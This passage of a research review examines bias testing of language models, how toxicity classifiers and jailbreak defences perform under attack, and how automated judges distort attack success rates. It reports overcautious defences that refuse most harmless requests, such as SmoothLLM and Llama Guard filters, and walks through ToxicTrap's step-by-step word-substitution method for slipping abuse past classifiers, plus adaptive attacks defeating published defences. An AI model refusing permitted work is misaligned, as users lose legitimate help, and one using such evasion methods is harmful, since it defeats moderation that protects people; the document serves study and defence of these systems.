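A second 2026 study, *Redirected, Not Removed* by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, tested seven models on seven kinds of task, including newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The researchers, who work for the security company Enkrypt AI, argue that safety training suppresses stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias but leaves them in place when it is less obvious, such as when a model is asked to fill in a blank in a sentence.

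Their figures don't fit that account neatly. GPT-5.4 mini refused 22.9% of the openly biased decisions but chose the stereotype in every one it answered, or about 77% of all prompts. On sentence completion, where the bias is less obvious, it refused 1.6% and followed the stereotype in 57% of its answers. The more obvious task produced more stereotypes, even with refusals counted as harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly went against the stereotype in another task where the bias is obvious, judging which of two scenarios is more plausible. These results support the simpler claim that measured bias depends heavily on the task.

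A more convincing result from Kumar and colleagues is that the models refused 13.6% of the time when asked which race fits a negative description, but 3.4% of the time when the description was positive. When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotype in both cases. Safety training seems to have taught them to avoid insults to one group more than matching compliments to another.

*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids forced choices in a different way, in tests of models that read images. Each question asks something damaging about a person in a picture, such as whether they committed a crime, and always includes "cannot determine" as the only correct answer. Any "yes" or "no" counts as bias, so a model that answered "no" for every face would get the worst possible score while treating everyone alike. The researchers pair each question with pictures of different groups,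 so comparing the answers across pictures would separate prejudice from overconfidence.

### A test that could settle it

An experimenter can test whether an attack revealed a prejudice or induced it by keeping the attack the same and swapping the groups. The test uses two groups and two negative traits, each a known stereotype of one group but not the other. The experimenter runs the same fabricated conversation on all four combinations and records how often the model agrees. The figures below are invented.

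| | Trait stereotyped for group 1 | Trait stereotyped for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 65% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 75% |

The model agrees with 77.5% of the claims that match a stereotype and 62.5% of those that don't. The second figure mostly reflects a tendency to agree, since no stereotype supports those claims. The 15-point difference depends on the match between group and trait. Safety training that protects one group more, or a trait that is easier to accept, could not alone explain it, because each group and each trait appears once among the matching claims and once among the others. Testing only matching claims, as CoBia does, would produce the 77.5% without showing how much of it came from the tendency to agree.

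The Silenced Bias Benchmark could already support a similar control, because one of its 16 categories consists of generic names, such as "Person A" and "Person B", that have no stereotypes attached. If suppression made a model pick one of these names half the time, a similar skew between nationalities would be poor evidence of prejudice.

Pushing models both toward and away from a stereotype would also help. *Bias in the Mirror*, by Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, tests how firmly a bias holds by having two copies of a model argue opposite sides of an issue to a neutral third copy. A model that is swayed equally by either side is just agreeable, while one that is swayed more easily toward the stereotype is biased.

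Researchers still need to check whether the biases found under attack predict how a model behaves without one. They could measure the matched difference for each model and group, then see whether the models with large differences also treat those groups worse on realistic requests like those in CAB. The published results don't allow this comparison, because none of the 11 models in CoBia or the 10 in the Silenced Bias Benchmark is among the nine that Staab and colleagues compared.

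## How far can toxicity classifiers be trusted under attack?

Websites use toxicity classifiers to decide which posts to publish, and researchers use them to count how many of a chatbot's replies are toxic. Perspective API, a free scoring service from the Google unit Jigsaw, has been used for both. Jigsaw built it for comment sections, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful text from training data, as a Jigsaw manager explained in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

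If a toxicity classifier misses misspelled insults, abusers can publish them. A study that relies on the same classifier will also underestimate how often an attack makes a chatbot write such insults.

### Edits that hide abuse

A classifier learns from the wording of its training data, so abusers look for wording that people understand but that is rare in that data. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes how misspellings, symbols in place of letters, repeated letters and stray punctuation lowered Perspective's toxicity score for an aggressive comment to that of a harmless one.

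Later attacks automate the search. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, present ToxicTrap, which needs only the classifier's scores in its recommended form:

1. Replace each word in turn with a blank placeholder and record how much the score changes. This ranks the words by importance.
2. Starting with the most important word, try 20 words with similar meanings, along with misspellings and look-alike characters.
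3. Discard any version that changes the part of speech or drifts too far from the original meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score.
4. Keep the best version and move on to the next word, until the classifier calls the text harmless or the attack reaches its limit on changed words.

The attack worked on about 99% of the toxic online comments that two classifiers had caught. It took fewer than 50 queries per comment on average and changed about 7% of the words. It worked 72% of the time against a classifier of tweets.

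Some attacks are counted as successful even though they removed the toxicity from the text. In the examples that Bespalov and colleagues print, two of the methods they tried replaced a slur with "wolf" and "fatigue", and the classifier correctly called the results harmless. The method they recommend usually kept an insult in place, but an automatic similarity score can't guarantee that one remains.

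### Harmless posts that look abusive

Classifiers also flag harmless posts as toxic, often posts about minority groups. Suppose a training set has 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones, and a group's name appears in 70 of the toxic comments and 90 of the harmless ones. Most comments that mention the group are harmless, but the name appears in 7% of toxic comments and only 1% of harmless ones. A classifier that treats words as independent evidence therefore multiplies the odds of toxicity by seven whenever the name appears. If a comment's other words suggest a 15% chance of toxicity, the name raises the estimate to 55%, and a filter with a 50% cut-off removes the comment.

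The same reliance on particular words makes classifiers miss implicit hate. Both errors appear in commercial services. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of these services in 2024 and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The table shows error rates on a dataset of mostly explicit hate and on one focused on implicit hate.

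| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

The services did worst on texts about particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The FABLE attack creates this kind of bias deliberately, but nobody had attacked these services.

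Some of the errors come from the choice of cut-off score. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet given a random hateful statement and a random harmless one, it would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower cut-off would catch much more of the hate but also flag more harmless statements. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on setting the cut-off.

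### Adversarial training for toxicity filters

Bespalov and colleagues retrained their tweet classifier on tweets altered by ToxicTrap and then attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%, with no loss of performance on ordinary tweets.

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) had objected that this defence requires the defender to know the attacker's vocabulary in advance, and that the attacker can easily change it. Bespalov and colleagues tested a similar case by training another classifier on five attacks other than ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap succeeded against it only 6% of the time. They suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns, so an attack with a different pattern might do better.

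The broader training also lowered the share of each category of tweet that the classifier identified, averaged over the three categories, from 71% to 64%. The 6% doesn't reflect this drop, because the researchers attacked only toxic tweets that the classifier already caught, not those that would get past it without any disguise.

### Switching off vulnerable attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which each have 144 *attention heads*, components that combine information from different words. They trained each model separately on ToxiGen and on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people. A white-box attacker then used gradients to pick word substitutions that changed the classifier's decision.

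To find the vulnerable heads, the researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and ran the model on the attacked texts. If the model's loss fell, that head had been helping the attack. On Jigsaw, one head stood out in each model, and switching it off raised accuracy on attacked comments from almost zero to 71% for RoBERTa and 51% for BERT. On ToxiGen, switching off the top head in each model recovered only about 24 points.

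The next table compares switching off the two most vulnerable heads with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training here means training on slightly shifted word representations, and augmentation means adding attacked texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary texts, then on attacked texts.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Augmentation |
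|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off heads needs no retraining and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point, but the details of the test make it a much less attractive defence than it first appears.

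The table shows zeros because the researchers kept only the texts on which the attack had succeeded (2,415 of 7,400 for RoBERTa on Jigsaw). Over the whole sample, the undefended filter would still have been right about 60% of the time.

Only 583 of those 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 76% of the successful attacks on RoBERTa, and 88% of those on BERT, must have made the filter flag a harmless comment. An abuser wants the filter to pass a toxic one instead. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude from a further test that the vulnerable heads on Jigsaw detect toxicity, and switching off such heads naturally makes a filter flag fewer comments.

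In that test, the defence, which switched off two heads in RoBERTa, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. Together these figures imply that the classifier missed about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. A website that adopted this defence would therefore let through far more ordinary abuse. The drop in accuracy looks small in the table only because 92% of the Jigsaw test comments are harmless.

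The ToxiGen results are a fairer test, because about half of those texts are toxic. On ToxiGen, augmentation was the best of the three defences and switching off heads was the weakest. On Jigsaw, however, augmentation cut ordinary accuracy by 6 and 11 points. Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. The table shows its best result, but one more pass through the data reduced accuracy on attacked comments from 43% to 11% for BERT and from 69% to 12% for RoBERTa.

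Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the models that had heads switched off against attacks designed for the original models. An adaptive attacker would design new substitutions against the remaining heads, and these results don't show how well the defence would work against those.

A direct attack on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, succeeded 80.5% of the time, but attacks designed on BERT or RoBERTa transferred to it at most 15% of the time. Switching off one of its 1,024 attention heads recovered 37 points on attacked texts. The researchers did not measure how this affected its accuracy on ordinary texts.

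### Is the gain equal across groups?

The gain from switching off two heads varied widely with the group a text was about. On Jigsaw with BERT, accuracy on attacked comments rose by 67 points overall, but by 50 for comments about Black people and 57.5 for comments about white people. It rose by 90 to 100 points for comments about Hindus and people with learning disabilities, but these figures are weak evidence because each comes from fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen with BERT, the gain was 41 points for Native Americans, compared with about 26 overall. The smallest gain on either dataset was about 10 points, for Chinese people on ToxiGen.

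Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that some groups are more vulnerable to attack. But accuracy starts near zero for every group, so their figures measure how much of the damage the defence repairs. Comparing vulnerability would require the attack's success rate for each group.

The differences on Jigsaw may also arise simply because some groups have a larger share of toxic comments. If switching off a toxicity detector mostly corrects errors on harmless comments, those groups will gain less. Reporting the results separately for toxic and harmless comments, as the equalized odds gap does, would show whether the defence itself treats groups differently.

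### How a judge inflates a low success rate

When a classifier scores an attack on a chatbot, its mistakes become part of the result. If s is the true attack success rate, then

reported rate = s × (share of toxic replies flagged) + (1 − s) × (share of harmless replies flagged)

Suppose an attack makes a chatbot write something toxic in 20 of 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 2%. A classifier judges the replies, flagging 90% of toxic ones and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 toxic replies and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A defence that stopped the attack completely would still leave a reported rate of 5%, so it would appear to cut the success rate by only about a quarter.

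At high success rates, the error is smaller and becomes an underestimate. If the true rate were 80%, the same judge would give 73%.

False positives distort results much more when an attacker makes repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker tries each request 50 times, and the study counts a success if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic replies and its errors are independent, a chatbot that never writes anything toxic will appear to fail on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, of requests.

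This happens in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. The full set contains only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it leaves out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that can make thousands of attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. In the example above, precision is 18 out of 67, and the correction reduces 6.7% to 1.8%, close to the true 2%.

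Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

False positives can also make a fair chatbot look prejudiced. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies about one religion and 15% of those about another, a chatbot that is never toxic will seem to be toxic three times as often about the second.

### Seven models, two rankings

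Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 harmful prompts to seven open models and scored the replies with two judges. One judge looks for fixed refusal phrases and counts almost any other reply as a successful attack. The other, the language model Phi-4, rates each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The prompts asked for help with topics such as violence and cybercrime, so the results concern judges more than toxicity.

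| Model | Refusal phrases | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the least safe model by the first judge and the safest by the strictest reading of the second. Much of the difference arises because the first judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones. As a result, the judge counted at least 49 refusals as successful attacks. Without them, Llama 3.1's attack success rate would be about 21%. The two judges rank the other six models in nearly the same order, unless partly harmful replies are left out.

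The second judge read only the first 500 characters of each reply, and it graded its own model's answers along with the rest. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human labels. They say that an early check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

### Benchmarks and software

The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) ran four safety benchmarks on five older models, then asked the models to summarise the same prompts instead. On hateful prompts from ToxiGen, the benchmark's classifier labelled 1.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies toxic in the original task and 29% in the summary task. The model was told to omit nothing, so an accurate summary of a hateful sentence would often be hateful too. Whether that counts as a safety failure depends on who asked for the summary and why.

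Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts for fields such as finance and chemical engineering, and Perspective flagged fewer of the replies. They conclude that specialised vocabulary easily fools classifiers, but the rewritten prompts may have led to milder replies. Human labels for the replies would help separate the two explanations.

When all four benchmarks' classifiers were run on every reply, most pairs barely agreed, with a kappa below 0.20. Some disagreement is reasonable, because polite instructions for a crime are harmful without being toxic. But even the two classifiers designed to detect toxic or hateful language, Perspective and one trained on ToxiGen, had a kappa of only 0.08 to 0.33.

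Software errors can distort results before a judge scores any reply. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolkit that reimplements twelve attacks and corrects mistakes in earlier code. One mistake affects attacks such as GCG, which search over tokens although a real attacker can only send text. Suppose the search picks the tokens "note" and "book" in a row. Typed as text, they may reach the model as the single token "notebook", and the attack that worked in the experiment then can't be carried out. Earlier tools checked for such merges within the attacker's suffix, but not where it joins the rest of the prompt.

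Fixing this and related errors raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same model, data and attack. The earlier code had made those models look safer than they were, whereas a judge's false positives make models look less safe. The toolkit's developers also found that a standard way of processing several prompts at once changed the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the replies matched those the model gave to the same prompts one at a time. Their version raised this to 71%.

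Studies also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria that include the absence of refusal phrases, a harmfulness score and a breach of one company's usage policy. The paper's judge removes irrelevant text from a reply and then checks whether the rest fully answers the harmful question. Its verdicts matched human labels on 97% of 330 replies that contained no obvious refusal. All the replies came from GPT-4o mini, and the human labellers used the same definition of success as the judge.

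Studies that used Perspective will soon be harder to check. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. To compare a new model with older results, researchers will have to rescore the old replies with another classifier, which is possible only if those replies were kept.

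## Which defences stop language models from being pushed into toxic output?

A developer can screen the prompt before it reaches the model, change how the model selects words, train the model to resist attacks, or check the reply before the user sees it. Most tests that measure toxicity directly use older models such as GPT-2. Tests on chat models usually count any harmful answer, not just hate speech.

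### Rejecting improbable prompts

Gradient searches tend to produce nonsense, so a filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is too high. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. In the chatbot attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues, a cut-off of 1,000 would catch the typical nonsense trigger but pass the typical message written from a one-word trigger.

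The same weakness appears on newer models. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter against six kinds of attack on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). The filter blocked 38% of the prompts with GCG suffixes and none of the others, so average attack success fell only from 10.0% to 9.5%.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that their perplexity filter cut attack success by 19% on average but lowered answer quality by 9%. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. The filter blocks improbable prompts, which can include harmless ones, and a blocked prompt gets no useful answer.

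### Masking the words that lead to abuse

A gentler approach is to remove only the part of the prompt that makes a toxic continuation likely. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, find those words from the model's own predictions. After each token of the prompt, the model already has a probability for every possible next token. Let rᵢ be its preference for words on a list of toxic terms over other words, after it has read the first i tokens. The contribution of token i is then

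cᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁

Suppose the chance of a toxic next word is 1% after the first word of a prompt, 2% after the second, 22% after the third and 20% after the fourth. The third word accounts for nearly all of the rise, so the defence masks it. The full method adds a second score by starting from the last token and restoring the earlier ones one at a time. It then replaces the highest-scoring 15% of tokens with blanks.

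Feng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic continuations. The table shows the output's toxicity, as measured by Perspective, and its perplexity, where a lower number means more fluent text.

| Defence | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 23.1 |
| Word filter with a list of toxic terms | 0.36 | 24.4 |
| FFNControl, applied during generation | 0.26 | 27.2 |
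| Masking words chosen by gradients | 0.24 | 23.4 |
| Masking words by the method above | 0.20 | 23.1 |

Masking words more than halved toxicity and barely changed fluency. Using gradients to choose which words to mask worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from masking itself.

The fluency figures don't show whether the model still answered the user's question. If a user quoted an insult and asked how to respond to it, the model would see the message without the insult. The method also depends on a list of toxic words, so it may miss irony and insinuation. The test prompts were not designed to get around the masking.

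### Replying without changing the subject

A chatbot can avoid a toxic reply by changing the subject. In 2020 Jing Xu and colleagues proposed a chatbot that checks its own draft reply and, if the draft is toxic, suggests a new topic from a list of 1,087. This is safe but makes for a poor conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues tried to keep the conversation on its subject:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply and runs a toxicity classifier on it.
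2. If the draft is toxic, an explanation method finds the word in the draft that contributed most to the classifier's verdict.
3. Another explanation method finds the word in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot's choice of that word.
4. The chatbot masks the word in the user's message, writes a new draft and checks it again. It repeats the process if necessary.

Masking one word was enough to defend against every attack except the one whose trigger was chosen partly for fluency, where about a tenth of cases needed two or three words masked. The method worked better than masking the attacker's actual trigger, because other words in the message sometimes contributed more to the toxic reply.

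The defence removed every reply that the classifier from step 1 flagged as toxic. That result is close to guaranteed, because the chatbot keeps redrafting until that classifier no longer flags the reply. In a more informative test, with 100,000 prompts for GPT-2, one round of masking cut the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to the same classifier, but by 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to a third classifier. The defence redrafts only what its own classifier flags, and that classifier was the least sensitive of the three, so outputs flagged only by the other two were never redrafted.

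The researchers also attacked the chatbot by hand and got toxic replies 10% of the time. One round of masking reduced these by 70%. People who rated 27 conversations per method found the redrafted replies more relevant and fluent than replies that changed the topic. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail when no particular word makes a sentence toxic.

### Steering the choice of words

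Developers can also intervene each time the model picks a token. In 2021 Alisa Liu and colleagues proposed DExperts, which uses two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. If z is the main model's score for a token, z⁻ the toxic model's and z⁺ the non-toxic model's, then

adjusted score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the next word is either an insult or a neutral word, and the main model gives the insult a 30% chance. The toxic model gives it 50% and the non-toxic model 5%. With α = 1, the chance of the insult falls to about 2%.

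Running three models for every token takes a lot of compute. The steering may also suppress more than insults. If the toxic training text often names a minority, the toxic model will give that name a high score, and the steering may keep the main model from mentioning the group at all.

Intervening during generation can also make the text less fluent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, FFNControl, which acts inside the network, cut toxicity to 0.26 but raised perplexity from 23.1 to 27.2, the largest increase in the table.

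Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, compared defences on Qwen 2.5, a chat model with 72 billion parameters. RAIN has the model evaluate its partial reply and go back when it finds a problem. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. DoubtProbe, the researchers' own method, filters prompts by turning each request into a structured outline and rebuilding the request from the outline alone. It blocks the request if important content is missing from the rebuilt version, which suggests that the prompt was hiding something. A separate check screens for openly harmful meaning.

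| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 9.7% | 1.1% | 22% |
| RAIN | 8.3% | 1.1% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% | 1,307% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly every attack in this test by refusing nearly everything, and it took 14 times as long as the undefended model. RAIN looks much better, although about 60% of its improvement comes from one of the nine sets of attack prompts, where the attack success rate fell from 83% to zero. On role-play prompts, it only cut the rate from 43% to 40%. DoubtProbe also did worst on role-play prompts, which still succeeded 25% of the time. It adds little delay because the model writes its reply while the filter runs. The timings come from only ten prompts.

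### Training the model to resist

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, works well on plain requests but much less well on disguised ones. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to several models, with up to 36 attempts each, and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Llama 2 answered 9% of the plain requests, GPT-4o 8% and Claude Sonnet 4 6%. When an attack disguised the requests, the figures rose to 97%, 98% and 60%.

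Developers can narrow this gap by including attacks in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses attacker models to write jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker whose prompts it kept out of training, to test whether resistance carries over to new attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests.

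A failure rate of 8.5% is still high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so OpenAI also runs tests in which attackers adjust to the model's answers, and passes the model only if it resists every attempt.

Another kind of training targets the model's internal activity. In 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful content no longer resembles what it was before, while its activity on harmless content stays the same. The aim is for the model to lose its thread as it begins to write something harmful, however the attacker worded the request. (MB-Defense also retrains the model, but to break planted triggers.)

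### Filtering the reply

An output filter is a separate classifier that reads a model's reply and blocks it if it is harmful. It can catch attacks whose prompts are disguised to look harmless, because a successful attack still has to produce a harmful reply. The next table gives results from Luo and Han, who measured attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and answer quality on three others.

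| Output filter | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Both, plus two more filters | 87.6% | −9.1% |

A second filter helped considerably, but the third and fourth together added only about four points.

Results for the same family of filters vary greatly between two studies, which used different attacks and target models. In one, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard to filter replies, and attack success fell only from 10.0% to 8.8%, a relative cut of 12%. The filter took 0.82 seconds.

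The studies disagree even more about how much the filters impair responses to harmless requests. Yin and colleagues found that models refused 71% of the harmless AlpacaEval requests with Llama Guard 2 and 83% with Llama Guard 3. In Luo and Han's tests, Llama Guard lowered answer quality on AlpacaEval by only 4%, which is hard to reconcile with refusing most of the requests. One of the studies may have set the filter up badly, so the high refusal rates that Yin and colleagues report for rival methods may be unreliable.

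### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that existed before the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used a large computing budget. They overcame 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit Breakers failed on every request in the test. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth 71%.

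None of these tests was about toxicity alone. The researchers tested ten of the 12 defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. They tested only two, including Circuit Breakers, against users trying to get harmful answers for themselves. They deliberately ignored the resources an attacker would need, so their results don't show how easily an ordinary user could defeat the defences. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

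Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers. Training them on a fixed set of attacks failed, but recomputing the attacks as the model learned gave real protection. Rivas and Frank found the same difference between the two methods on income data.

### Combining filters in CASCADE

Developers can combine defences in the hope that some will cover the gaps in others. Luo and Han selected combinations from 15 defences and tested them against five attacks chosen from 19.

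| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters, a modified prompt and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two prompt filters and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two prompt filters needing less memory | 86.7% | −9.6% | none |

Together, the filters in the first row have 43 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model Luo and Han timed them on.

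Attacks that got past the prompt filters were also more likely to get past the output filters. The two prompt filters in the second row cut attack success by 82.3% on their own, and the two output filters by 83.7%. If the two pairs failed independently, about 2.9% of the originally successful attacks would get past both (0.177 × 0.163), but the measured figure was 5.4%.

The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they cut attack success by 85% to 100%. On 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, the undefended models refused none, while models refused 7% to 8% with the two larger combinations and 1.2% with the smallest. The larger combinations hardly changed answer quality on ordinary instructions. Most users might therefore never notice the extra refusals, but people who work on sensitive subjects, such as hate speech researchers, would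 see them more often.

CASCADE was not tested against adaptive attackers. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. One of the five attacks is called Adaptive, but nobody redesigned it for these filters.

### Grading prompts with SelfGrader

SelfGrader uses a language model as a prompt filter. It asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100, but doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probability the model gives to each number and takes a weighted average, s⁺. It then asks how benign the prompt is, which gives s⁻, and combines the two:

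score = 0.5 × s⁺ + 0.5 × (100 − s⁻)

The filter blocks any prompt that scores above 50. Suppose a student asks about the history of a racist movement, and the model grades the question 62 for malice and 70 for benignity. The malice grade alone would block the question, but the combined score is 46, so the filter passes it.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Llama 3, the filter cut average attack success from 10.0% to 0.11%, with a delay of 0.77 seconds. Llama 3 already resisted most of the attacks, so the share of attack prompts that passed the filter is a better measure of the filter. That share was 2.5% overall and 12% for prompts translated into other languages. The filter wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 29% without the question about benignity.

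Even with a false alarm rate of 1.9%, most of the prompts a filter blocks can be harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks, and the filter blocks about 975 of them. It also blocks about 19,000 harmless prompts, which make up 95% of all the prompts it blocks. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be lower, because some of the harmless test prompts were written to look suspicious.

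Unlike CASCADE, SelfGrader was tested against adaptive attacks. In one test, an automatic search looked for suffixes that would make the filter approve a prompt, and found none that worked. In others, attackers revised their prompts using feedback from the filter and the target model, and average attack success was about 40 percentage points lower than with Llama Guard. The filter's designers ran these tests themselves. Nasr and colleagues' success in breaking 12 defences is a good reason to wait until outside attackers, including skilled people, have tested the filter before relying on the result.

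### Can anyone guarantee a limit on bias?

A certificate for a language model would prove that no prompt within a stated limit can push the model's bias above a stated level. Testing every prompt is impossible because even short triggers have too many variants.

A statistical bound is easier to get. Suppose an auditor draws n random pairs of prompts that differ only in the group named, and records whether the model refuses each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the true gap in refusal rates is, with 95% confidence, within

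√(7.4 / n)

of the measured gap. With 10,000 pairs and a measured gap of 3 percentage points, the true gap is at most about 5.7 points.

This bound covers random prompts, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one variant in 100,000 makes the model abusive, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, while a search through a million will find about ten.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for SelfGrader, but it is not a certificate against new attacks. It says that the filter's malice score, s⁺, differs from the correct score by at most

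(errors in the example grades) + (mismatch in the scale) + 100 × (ε + ε′)

where ε is the error in learning the grading rule from examples and ε′ is the model's own error in applying it. Suppose a prompt deserves a score of 80. The bound guarantees a malice score above 50 only if the whole expression is below 30. A successful attack is one that makes the model misjudge the prompt, which means a large ε′, and the theorem does not limit ε′ in advance.

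Developers can also try to reduce bias during training, though success isn't guaranteed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for following instructions well, perpetuates the model's biases. The paper proposes adjusting the rewards so that two prompts differing only in the group named have the same expected reward. The researchers collected about 2,500 such pairs and labelled whether the group affects what a correct answer needs, because some differences are justified, for example when a medical risk depends on ancestry. They report more consistent answers across groups with no loss of quality.

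### What the developers report

The companies' own safety reports include some results on hate and bias, but fewer on how well models resist attacks in this area. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. Astra scored lower on hateful requests that combine text and images, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its fixed jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could make Astra write hate speech. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra classifiers it uses in its products.

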